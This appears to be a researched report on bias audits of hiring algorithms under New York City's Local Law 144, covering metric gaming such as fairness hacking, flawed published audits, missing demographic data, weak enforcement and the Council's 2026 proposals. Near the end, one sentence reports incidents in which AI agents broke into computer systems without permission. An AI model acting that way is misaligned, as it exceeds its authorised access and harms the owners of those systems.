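If every auditor uses the same formula, applicants can compare employers, and an official can easily see whether a published table lacks a required figure. But a vendor that knows the formula can design its tool to do well on it. Suppose 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median. The vendor switches to a model that moves five women from just below the median to just above it, and five men from just above to just below. The ratio rises from 0.82 to 1.0, but an employer that interviews the top 20 would still interview the same people.

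An auditor with more freedom could test the top 20, or look at age if the tool seemed to penalise long careers. But an auditor who wanted to please a client could also choose whatever made the tool look good. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) gives that name to reporting only the measures on which a system does well, or adding and removing groups until the system seems fair. New York's rule makes this harder by fixing the formula and the groups.

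The rule does much less to control which data the auditor uses. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be possible to "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said they would never do this. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women in the long run, a true ratio of 0.75, and 200 men and 200 women apply each month. In any one month, the ratio has roughly a one in three chance of reaching 0.8 by luck. Over a year, at least one month will almost certainly look acceptable. If the auditor had to use all twelve months together, the ratio would reach 0.8 only about one time in twenty.

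A company can do something similar by training many models and choosing one that seems fair on a particular sample, but the result may not hold for other people. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. D-hacking can also happen by accident, when a developer looks for the fairest model but doesn't test it on enough new data.

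Black and colleagues demonstrated this with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four types of model, using software meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates. They repeated this ten times, each time randomly splitting the data into training and test sets. On average, logistic regression had the largest gap, 20 percentage points, while the others had gaps of 9 to 11. But in its best run the gap was under 7 points, the smallest of the four models. A lender could therefore make logistic regression look like the fairest type of model by reporting only that run.

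They then trained models on data from one county and tested them on a more rural area near Boston. The gap for logistic regression grew from 9 to 31 points. They also trained models to predict income in California and tested them in Tennessee. All eight models in the two experiments had larger gaps in the new place. These are small demonstrations with standard datasets, and none involved a hiring tool, but they give good reason to doubt an audit that relies on one sample.

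### Reporting several cut-offs and registering the plan

The simplest way to improve New York's test would be to report the impact ratio at the employer's real cut-off, and at several others if the cut-off varies between jobs. The auditor already has every score, so this would take little extra work. A vendor would also find it harder to adjust a model to pass at the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% than at the median alone. But testing more cut-offs raises the chance of a false alarm, and few people remain at strict ones. If only ten people from a group apply and the employer interviews the top 5%, the ratio will be almost meaningless, so the auditor should also report how uncertain the ratio is.

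Black and colleagues suggest that companies register their test plan in advance and keep a record of every analysis they run. For a hiring tool, the plan could specify the dates, jobs, groups and cut-offs, and how the auditor will treat missing data. The auditor could still choose a test that suited the tool, but would have to do so before knowing which choice gave the best result. The report could present any extra analyses separately.

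Registration works less well with historical data because the company may have looked at the results before it wrote the plan. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the method has important limits outside experiments. An employer could partly avoid this problem by registering each plan before the year it covers, for example by committing in December to audit all of the next year's applications.

Black and colleagues also propose that regulators test models on data that developers have not seen, much as bank regulators use undisclosed scenarios in stress tests. The regulator would have to replace the data regularly, since developers can gradually fit their models even to a hidden test set. The results also might not hold for a particular employer's applicants, as with pymetrics' bias set.

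None of this would stop an employer from giving its auditor false records. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited tools at random, test them together with their developers and auditors, and check whether the results match the data in the audit.

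## What the published New York audits measured

Employers and vendors began publishing bias audits under Local Law 144 in the summer of 2023. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, in 44 reports on the websites of 31 organisations. One report can cover several tools or jobs, so they counted each combination of organisation, vendor, tool, job, auditor and year as a separate audit. This gave them 116 audits, none of which dealt only with promotions.

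Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has filed a complaint against a company that sells hiring tests, so they are not neutral about these tools. But the team published its dataset and code, and anyone can compare its figures with the original reports.

### How the researchers built the dataset

The researchers knew of no public register of audits, so they spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites. One audit on an auditor's site often led them to others. Employers tended to post each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one, so the researchers saved permanent copies. They had to leave out one report that disappeared before they had preserved it properly.

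The audits came as PDF reports, slides and web pages. The researchers wrote code to extract the tables and copied the rest by hand. Each row of their dataset holds the result for one group, such as Asian women, with the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio. The researchers read the text around the tables to find out where the data came from, then checked every entry against the original.

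In several audits, a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, although all three figures were in the same table. The researchers recorded these figures as published because any correction would have been a guess, so their dataset includes the auditors' mistakes.

### Real applicants, invented applicants and random numbers

Auditors used historical data, meaning records from real use of a tool, in 75% of the reports and test data in 16%. The researchers could not tell which kind auditors used in the remaining 9%.

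At least one audit, of a tool from the company Landed, used a random-number function in Python, rather than the tool, to score invented applicants. If every group's scores come from the same range, every impact ratio in a large sample will be close to 1 whether the tool is fair or biased.

Test data can be much better than this. *FairNow*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes a method that creates synthetic résumés when an employer has too few real ones. If the auditor runs these résumés through the tool being audited, the scores at least come from that tool, though the résumés may not resemble those of real applicants.

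Historical data often comes from many employers, which is a different weakness. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), posted on Pfizer's website, pools data from several employers and covers applicants across the United States in 2021 and 2022. Conductor AI's *AEDT Bias Audit* (2024), posted by the asset manager Franklin Templeton, also combines several employers and many kinds of job. The city's rule permits this, but Gerchick and colleagues found it was often impossible to tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

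Basic facts were also missing. In 62% of audits, the researchers could not identify the job the tool was used for, which the law does not require employers to state. In 86%, they could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law does require. In 3.4%, they could not find the auditor's name.

### The same results on several websites

Gerchick and colleagues noticed that different employers had sometimes published identical numbers without saying so, which they call "silent duplicates". Two results had to match on the tool, the group and the number of applications, and usually also on the impact ratio and the dates of the data. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and the clothing retailer Burlington seemed to share some underlying analyses. DCI Consulting Group conducted every audit with silent duplicates.

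Duplicate results also appeared within a single report. HireVue's assessments sort applicants into three tiers, and employers choose whether the middle tier counts as a pass. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024), an audit for Burlington, therefore compares the groups at both cut-offs. In an earlier Burlington report, women of two or more races had exactly the same result at both cut-offs, unlike the other groups in the table. Gerchick and colleagues could not determine why. It might be a coincidence in a very small group or a copying error.

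Employers can also share an audit openly. The trading firm Jump Trading hosts BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), prepared for the vendor Eightfold AI. The data company NetApp posted BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023). This earlier audit of the same model is marked as intended for a whole class of Eightfold's clients. Sharing is reasonable if the audit is meant to show how a vendor's model behaves across its customers, but the same figures on four employers' websites are still only one piece of evidence.

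The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. Without a version number for the tool, readers could not tell whether a ratio rose from one year to the next because the vendor had changed the model or because the auditor had changed the data.

### Why 53% and 96% can both be right

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule, in 53% of audits. In an earlier study they cite, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that 96% of impact ratios exceeded 0.8. Both findings can hold because the 53% is a share of audits, while the 96% is a share of 386 individual ratios from 13 reports.

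A full audit under the city's rule has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. A single low ratio puts an audit among the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues also grouped the ratios in each audit into sets, with the sex ratios in one set and the race ratios in another, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 23% of the sets.

All of these figures could describe much the same situation. Suppose there are ten audits, each with 23 ratios in three sets, and nine of the 230 ratios are low. If those nine fall in seven sets from five of the audits, about 4% of the ratios are low, 23% of the sets contain a low ratio, and half of the audits do.

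| Unit counted | Ten invented audits | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Audits with a ratio below 0.8 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 53% (Gerchick and colleagues) |
| Sets with a ratio below 0.8 | 7 of 30 (23%) | 23% (Gerchick and colleagues) |
| Ratios not above 0.8 | 9 of 230 (4%) | 4% (Wright and colleagues) |

The two teams also studied different collections of audits, so their results need not match this neatly, but most of the apparent conflict comes from the different units, which are easy to confuse. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public job agency in Barcelona, cites the earlier finding as 96% of posted *audits* having ratios above 0.80. That would mean about one audit in 25 has low ratios, but Gerchick and colleagues found them in more than half.

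The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White group's. The rest had no clear pattern. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups, which often fall under the 2% exemption.

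Small groups can produce low ratios by chance, but Gerchick and colleagues don't estimate how many audits of perfectly fair tools would contain one. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, shows how much such a baseline can matter. He simulated audits that recommend a method for making a model fairer. The recommendation changed in 37% of comparisons when he hid some people's race and sex from the methods, but it changed in 54% when he kept all the labels and reran the audit with different random choices and a different sample of the data.

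### Ratios that should not exist

The city's rule defines an impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio cannot be above 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits.

Nearly all the audits that compared groups against one other than the most successful seem to be DCI's audits of HireVue tools. DCI's reports describe a way of combining data that sometimes had this result. In the only other case, the auditor seems to have chosen the most successful group among those with more than 2% of applicants, although a smaller group did better.

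The choice of comparison group can affect whether a tool seems to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A, 45% of group B and 38% of group C. Compared with group A, group C has a ratio of 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If the auditor compares every group with group B instead, group C's ratio is 0.84 and group A's is 1.11. A reader can recover the 0.76 by dividing 0.84 by 1.11, as long as the auditor used one comparison group throughout.

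These figures also imply that DCI conducted roughly half of the 116 audits, although it produced only 20% of the reports, so any percentage of audits in the study depends heavily on one firm's habits. The 54% is better evidence of how DCI calculated ratios than of how auditors in general did.

For some tools, the ratio has the opposite meaning. HackerRank, which sells coding tests, published audits of its plagiarism detector, where being "selected" means being suspected of plagiarism. A group with a ratio of 0.5 is flagged half as often as the most flagged group, so a low ratio is good for a group. The researchers left such tools out of their analysis of ratios.

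### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

An auditor can calculate a group's selection rate only from applicants whose group is known. In 83% of audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing, and in several, the people with missing data far outnumbered those with complete data. The rule requires the auditor to publish how many people the calculation leaves out, but not how the tool treated them.

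Gerchick and colleagues used this number to calculate how far the true ratio could be from the published one. Suppose a tool selected $s$ of the $n$ applicants who are known to belong to a group, and that $x$ other applicants are of unknown group. If $k$ of those belong to the group and the tool selected $j$ of the $k$, the group's true selection rate is

$$\frac{s+j}{n+k}, \qquad 0 \le j \le k \le x$$

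Each additional rejected member lowers the rate, so it is lowest when all $x$ people belong to the group and the tool rejected them all ($k = x$, $j = 0$). Each additional selected member raises it, so it is highest when all of them belong to the group and the tool selected them all ($j = k = x$). The true rate must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

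To get a range for the impact ratio, the researchers divided both ends by the published rate of the most successful group.

Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 known members of a group, 60 applicants did not have a recorded group, and the highest selection rate for any group was 55%. The published ratio is 0.50 / 0.55 = 0.91.

| Assumption about the 60 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
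|---|---|---|
| None belong to the group | 50 of 100 | 0.91 |
| All belong to it and the tool rejected them | 50 of 160 | 0.57 |
| All belong to it and the tool selected them | 110 of 160 | 1.25 |
| Half belong to it and the tool rejected that half | 50 of 130 | 0.70 |
| Half belong to it and the tool selected that half | 80 of 130 | 1.12 |

The ratio could range from 0.57 to 1.25. At the upper end, this group would have the highest success rate, so its ratio under the city's rule would be 1 and the former top group's would be 0.80. The ratio could also fall outside this range, because the range assumes the top group's rate stays at 55%, and some of the unknown applicants could belong to the top group.

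### How worried a reader should be about the missing data

Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8 when they assumed that everyone with missing data could belong to whichever group they were examining. The share fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

The extreme assumption cannot be true for every group at once, since the people with missing data can't all be Black women and also all be White men. It is especially implausible for very small groups, such as Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, where a little missing data makes almost any ratio possible. The researchers accept that the assumption is unlikely to hold. They used it for their main results because it assumes the least, and because they read earlier research as suggesting that people with missing data would not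 have the same mix of groups as everyone else.

The proportional assumption seems a better starting point for large groups. pymetrics found almost no link between applicants' demographics and their willingness to disclose them, though that was the company's own study of four employers. But the 28% comes from lower bounds, which assume that the tool rejected every missing member of the group. Both percentages measure how little some of the audits can rule out, not how many tools violate the four-fifths rule.

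A reader could instead calculate how differently the tool would have to treat the missing applicants for the verdict to change. In the example, suppose half of the 60 belong to the group. The ratio falls below 0.8 only if the tool selected at most 7 of those 30, or 23%, compared with 50% of the known members. That could happen if people who skip the demographic questions also submit much worse applications.

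The auditor could narrow the range considerably with almost no extra work, because the tool's decisions about the 60 applicants of unknown race are on record. If the tool selected 40 of them, it rejected only 20. At worst, all 20 belong to the group. The group's selection rate is then 50 of 120, and the lowest possible ratio rises from 0.57 to 0.76 (again with the top group at 55%). Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for people with unknown demographics.

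### A vendor's audit in 2026

Audits can still leave out most of a system's assessments because demographic data is missing. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) presents BABL AI's latest audit of the Eightfold Matching Model, which rates how well a candidate fits a job from zero to five stars. The model passed every section, and its lowest impact ratio was 0.880. The calculation for sex used 23.8 million assessments and left out 75.0 million in which the candidate's sex was unknown. The calculation for race used 15.4 million and left out 85.6 million, or about 85%.

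Under the extreme assumption, men's published ratio of 0.962 could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.50, a range too wide to show whether it is above or below 0.8. Under the proportional assumption, the missing candidates include the same share of men as the known ones. If missing women also score like known women, men's ratio falls below 0.8 only if fewer than 47% of the missing men reach the median, compared with 60.5% of the known men. The gap between men and women would then have to be about 16 percentage points among the missing candidates, compared with 2.3 among the known ones. This seems unlikely, so the audit is decent evidence against a large overall gap between men and women in the share reaching the median. It is weaker evidence about race, where more of the data is missing.

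The previous year's report, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), defines the scoring rate as the share of a group with a score above the population median. It gives every group a rate between 59% and 70%, which is odd because at most half of any set of people can score above its median. The calculation may also have counted people at the median, who would be numerous because scores come in half-star steps. Eightfold AI describes the 2026 calculation as "at or above" the median. Alternatively, the median may have come from a larger population that included people with missing data, who would then have to have scored lower on average.

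Counting scores exactly at the median can change the ratio noticeably. If 40% of one group and 30% of another score above the median, the ratio is 0.75. If another 20% of each group score exactly at the median and the auditor counts them too, the ratio rises to 50 / 60, or 0.83.

The 2025 report also contains an error of the kind Gerchick and colleagues describe. The published rates are 59.9% for men and 62.4% for women, a ratio of 0.96, but the table gives 0.932. The error changes nothing important, since both figures satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the vendor also passed a criterion requiring its calculations to be accurate.

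### What auditors say about the work

Auditors blame many of these weaknesses on the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of Eticas.ai object to the unrestricted choice of data and to the 2% exemption, which lets auditors leave out small groups. Using census figures, they show that even if an employer's applicants had the same demographic mix as New York City, auditors could leave out eight of the 16 combinations of sex and race in their table.

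They also think the audits stop too early. An auditor who has only the model's scores doesn't know who got an offer or accepted it, and they compare relying on those scores to judging a finished dish by one ingredient. In their experience, technical choices made before the model runs and human decisions made afterwards can both change the outcome significantly. They don't discuss applicants of unknown race or sex, which Gerchick and colleagues found to be the most widespread difficulty. This omission is surprising because they automate the calculation, and their software can only count the applicants it can classify.

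It is not always obvious which data an audit should use. IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144*, guidance from an association of privacy professionals, notes that applicants for New York jobs may live outside the state, so limiting the data to city residents could distort it. A company might reasonably use one to three years of data, depending on how many people apply. It may also need records that only the vendor holds, and the law does not require vendors to help.

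Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. Several would make audits easier to find and compare: a public register, permanent copies of old audits, and a standard machine-readable format that includes the tool's version and the dates of the data. To improve the measurements, they also want auditors to have more access to the tools, examine more groups (such as disabled and older applicants), calculate the effect of missing data, and explain both how they combined employers' records and what happens at cut-offs other than the median.

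The remaining proposals are that laws should set rules for when an auditor may declare that a tool has passed, require the employer to explain who is responsible for acting on the results, and make employers register an audit before they use a tool. Rules for passing a tool seem badly needed. BABL AI had passed tools for which most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything. Another vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

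Gerchick and colleagues admit that many of their proposals would be hard to carry out. Publishing the tool's selection rate for people of unknown race or sex would not be hard, and it would probably do the most to help readers interpret the existing figures.

### What an applicant can learn about one employer

An applicant to Jump Trading who reads the Eightfold audit on the firm's website can reasonably infer that the firm uses the model or has considered using it. The audit is also fairly good evidence that, among applications to Eightfold's customers where the person's sex is known, men and women are about equally likely to score in the upper part of the range.

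The applicant learns almost nothing from the audit about Jump Trading's own hiring. The tables combine applicants to different employers, so they can hide a disparity at a single firm. Employers can adjust the model's requirements for each job, but Eightfold ran the test without any specific adjustment, according to BABL AI's report. The audit also uses the median score as its cutoff, but a firm with many applicants might interview only those with the highest scores.

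A bad result would be just as hard to interpret. If the pooled ratio for Black applicants were 0.7, the cause might be a few large employers whose applicants or settings differed from Jump Trading's. The applicant would have good reason to ask Jump Trading for its own figures, but could not conclude from the pooled ratio that the firm was rejecting Black applicants unfairly.

Some employers have commissioned audits of their own use of a tool. Morgan Stanley, for example, published audits in 2023 and 2024 of how it used the same Eightfold model to score applicants. Such an audit can support a conclusion about the employer if the data comes from its own recent applicants for a named type of job, the auditor uses the employer's real cut-off, and few applicants are missing demographic data. Few of the 116 audits included enough information for a reader to check all of these conditions.

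## Which New York employers published audits, and how the city checked

Few employers have published a bias audit under Local Law 144, and it is hard to know how many should have. A Cornell-led team searched employers' websites for audits a few months after enforcement began in July 2023. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how well the city agency DCWP had enforced the law.

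### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell students to look for audits as a job applicant might. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for a bias audit or the notice that tells applicants about the tool. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked everything the students had recorded and discarded other kinds of document, such as diversity reports.

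| Employers, autumn 2023 | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and they missed some. The researchers found two more audits by emailing the employers.

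Most of the employers were on the researchers' list because they had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. The researchers had also added the employers from a pilot search, which had found 14 audits posted by employers. They drew the 391 at random from a list of 511, so the sample probably included about 11 of those 14 employers. Some of them may have qualified for the list anyway. But if more than half of the 18 audits came from employers already known to have posted one, probably fewer than 5% of the other employers had posted one.

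### Null compliance

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if it uses a tool that the law covers, which depends partly on how much weight the employer gives to the tool's output, and outsiders cannot see that. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can find an audit or notice, or tell whether the law required one. The term describes what the public knows, so an employer in this category may or may not be complying.

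Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations, which have different legal consequences:

| Why an audit or notice may be missing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
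| It commissioned an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the audit summary has to be conspicuous |

To calculate a compliance rate, the researchers would have needed to know how many of the 267 employers with openings in the city used a covered tool. *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black's article for the Cybersecurity Law Report, cites studies suggesting that about 75% of large companies use hiring tools of this general kind. If the law covered all of those tools, about 200 of the 267 employers would have needed an audit, and the 14 that posted one would be 7% of them. If the city's narrow definition covered only 50 employers, the rate would be 28%, and if it covered only the 14 that posted audits, the rate would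 be 100%.

Even the 14 may include employers that did not need an audit. One employer in the study posted an audit under a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover its tool. A cautious company might do this to avoid a dispute, or a vendor might encourage it for the publicity.

### Why employers stayed out

Wright and colleagues received 26 completed surveys from employers, of which 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs to comply. The researchers had sent 387 emails in that round, so the employers that answered may not be typical.

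Soon after the law took effect, Paul White, who audits companies' employment practices, told Fleischer-Black that several of his clients had put their audits aside once the city published its final rule. These clients argued that people were involved enough in their decisions for the law not to apply. Lawyers told Fleischer-Black that they had heard the same argument from their own clients.

K.C. Halm, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed out a weakness in it. If a tool discards hundreds of résumés and leaves 30 for a recruiter to read, the employer has arguably relied on the tool alone to reject the rest. This seems right, at least where nobody looks at the discarded applications, because anything else the recruiter considers then affects only the remaining 30 applicants.

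Some companies may also have thought that "publishing" an audit meant showing it only to candidates. That reading is hard to defend, because the law requires employers to put the summary on a website.

In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, said that some employers had stopped using AI in hiring because of the law. Some of his clients had hoped AI would help them reach candidates from underrepresented groups and worried that they would now reach fewer, but the article gives no evidence that the tools had helped. Wright and colleagues say that dropping the tools necessarily reduces algorithmic bias but could raise or lower discrimination overall, since human recruiters may be more or less biased than the tools.

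According to Wright and colleagues, several auditing firms told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. An employer's lawyers might reasonably fear that a published ratio of 0.6 would help a claimant in a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down its posted audit, which had ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

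Selective posting would make the tools in use look better than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If 40% of the employers with good results post them, but only 10% of the others do, the public sees 20 good audits and five bad ones, so the share with a low ratio appears to be a fifth instead of half. But employers don't hide every bad result, since Gerchick and colleagues found a low ratio in 53% of the published audits they collected. Some selective posting seems likely, but nobody knows how much.

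### Complaints that did not reach the agency

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told a City Council committee that the agency had not received many complaints about this law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and took an "education-first approach".

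A low number of complaints is not good evidence that employers are complying, because applicants may be unable to recognise a violation or report it easily. An applicant who does not know that software scored the application has no reason to complain, and an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to tell applicants about the software.

The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025 and covering July 2023 to June 2025, found that reporting a complaint was also difficult. State auditors phoned 311, the city's public helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about automated tools, and that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly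 broken the law.

*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT services company, puts the number of calls at 12, with three reaching the right place. Even from so few calls, it is fairly safe to infer that more than 40% of real complaints made by phone would have failed to reach the right place. The same post says that DCWP received two complaints in two years, a count that is therefore very weak evidence of how many employers were breaking the law.

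### One problem or seventeen

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems.

DLA Piper attributes the difference mainly to how DCWP did its review. The agency did not use the Enforcement Workbook, its formal procedure for such reviews. It also did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which has technical staff. The 17 problems the state auditors found concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. An official who checks only that a web page exists and contains a recent table of impact ratios would miss most problems of this kind.

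The two totals count problems, not companies, so the 17 may come from far fewer than 17 companies. The problems are only possible violations, and DCWP has not agreed to investigate them fully. But the true number could be higher. If the 32 companies left out the date they first used the tool as often as the employers in Gerchick and colleagues' collection did (86%), this omission alone would produce about 27 problems.

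Timko and Schmidt have a stake in the subject because they work for DCI Consulting Group, which carried out roughly half of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Some of the 17 problems may concern their firm's work. But their account is as critical of the city as DLA Piper's, and the two accounts agree on the main figures.

Neither review could find an employer that was using a tool without disclosing it, because the 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. If 200 employers in the city used a covered tool and 32 had posted an audit, even a perfect review of those 32 would reveal nothing about the other 168, whose websites would look just like those of employers with no tool. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx as *Addressing Housing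 Discrimination Complaints* (2025), DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

Officials therefore need evidence from sources other than employers' websites. The state auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for the names of vendors and employers that the law might cover. DCWP could also ask vendors for lists of their New York customers, or ask employers to demonstrate their hiring software.

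Accounts differ on whether DCWP may investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives it no power to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt, the state auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely attempted it. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists subpoenas among the commissioner's powers, which supports the state auditors' view, though the alert is mostly about consumer protection law.

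Wright and colleagues would change the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they want a public register of audits. These changes would end most arguments about whether a known tool is covered, but an employer could still say nothing about its tool. The city could close this gap by requiring every large employer to file an annual statement naming its hiring tools or declaring that it has none. The city would then know how many employers needed an audit, and an employer that filed nothing would clearly be in violation.

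### The agency's response and the new commissioner

In its response to the Comptroller, DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The explanation about resources is reasonable, but the claim about non-compliance is weak, because DCWP had mostly waited for complaints and reviewed companies that had already published audits. It would probably have seen no such evidence even if violations were common.

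Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to publish clearer instructions for complaints, track each complaint to its conclusion, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. It rejected the proposals most likely to uncover new cases, which were to study why it received so few complaints and to create a process for finding unreported violations.

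The agency has since become more aggressive about enforcement in general. Its new commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's alert *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). WilmerHale reports that Mamdani has given DCWP more money and staff, and that a new research and analytics division will help with investigations that rely on data. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

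Local Law 144 is one of those laws, but there is no public record of a penalty under it as of early December 2026, more than three years after enforcement began. No employer is publicly known to be under investigation either, though DCWP could be investigating without announcing it. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions during the Comptroller's audit period as rare, which implies that there were some, but they do not mention a fine. Levine's best-known action for job seekers was instead part of a campaign against predatory practices by employment agencies. In February 2026, DCWP inspected agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them (DCWP, 2026).

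### The City Council's proposals

In response to the weak enforcement, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won also introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP, where New Yorkers could complain about algorithms used in hiring, housing and credit. Supporters say it would remedy gaps in enforcement of the hiring law, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The office could keep complaints from getting lost, but applicants would still need to know that a tool had scored them.

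On 5 October 2026 the whole Council held a ten-hour hearing on the risks of AI, with 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that the hearing followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems without permission, and that the speakers included representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Hiring tools were only a small part of the background. One of the bills under discussion, Introduction 2602, would extend outside checks well beyond hiring by requiring a third party to validate AI systems before anyone could market, sell or deploy them.

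Supporters of new rules argued that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group that testified, reports that none of the four companies' representatives could estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe or confirm that their company had insurance against one. Council Speaker Julie Menin and other members wanted AI companies to be accountable for the harm they cause. Menin had told Fortune that the Council was not trying to stifle innovation (Gioino, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, 2026).

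The US Chamber of Commerce objected to much of the package. In its written testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued that Introduction 2602 could work as a system of government approval and would burden common, low-risk software. The Chamber wanted the city to limit the requirement to clearly defined high-risk uses and replace mandatory approval with risk assessments and documentation. It also said the city should set its standards before enforcing them, since businesses cannot otherwise estimate the cost of compliance.

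The history of Local Law 144 supports this last argument, since DCWP needed two drafts and a final rule before auditors knew what to calculate. Validating a system before its release would be even harder, because the validator would have only documents and test data.

The Chamber also opposed bills that would let private citizens sue and would reward whistleblowers, saying they could encourage speculative lawsuits. For hiring tools, however, rewards could help reveal what website searches cannot, because an employer's recruiters know what software they use and how far they rely on it.

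The Chamber's alternative would need a way to determine which uses are high-risk. If each company could decide this for itself, an official who found no risk assessment would again be unable to tell whether the company had broken the law or the law didn't apply to it.

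## The 2026 study of four million pymetrics decisions

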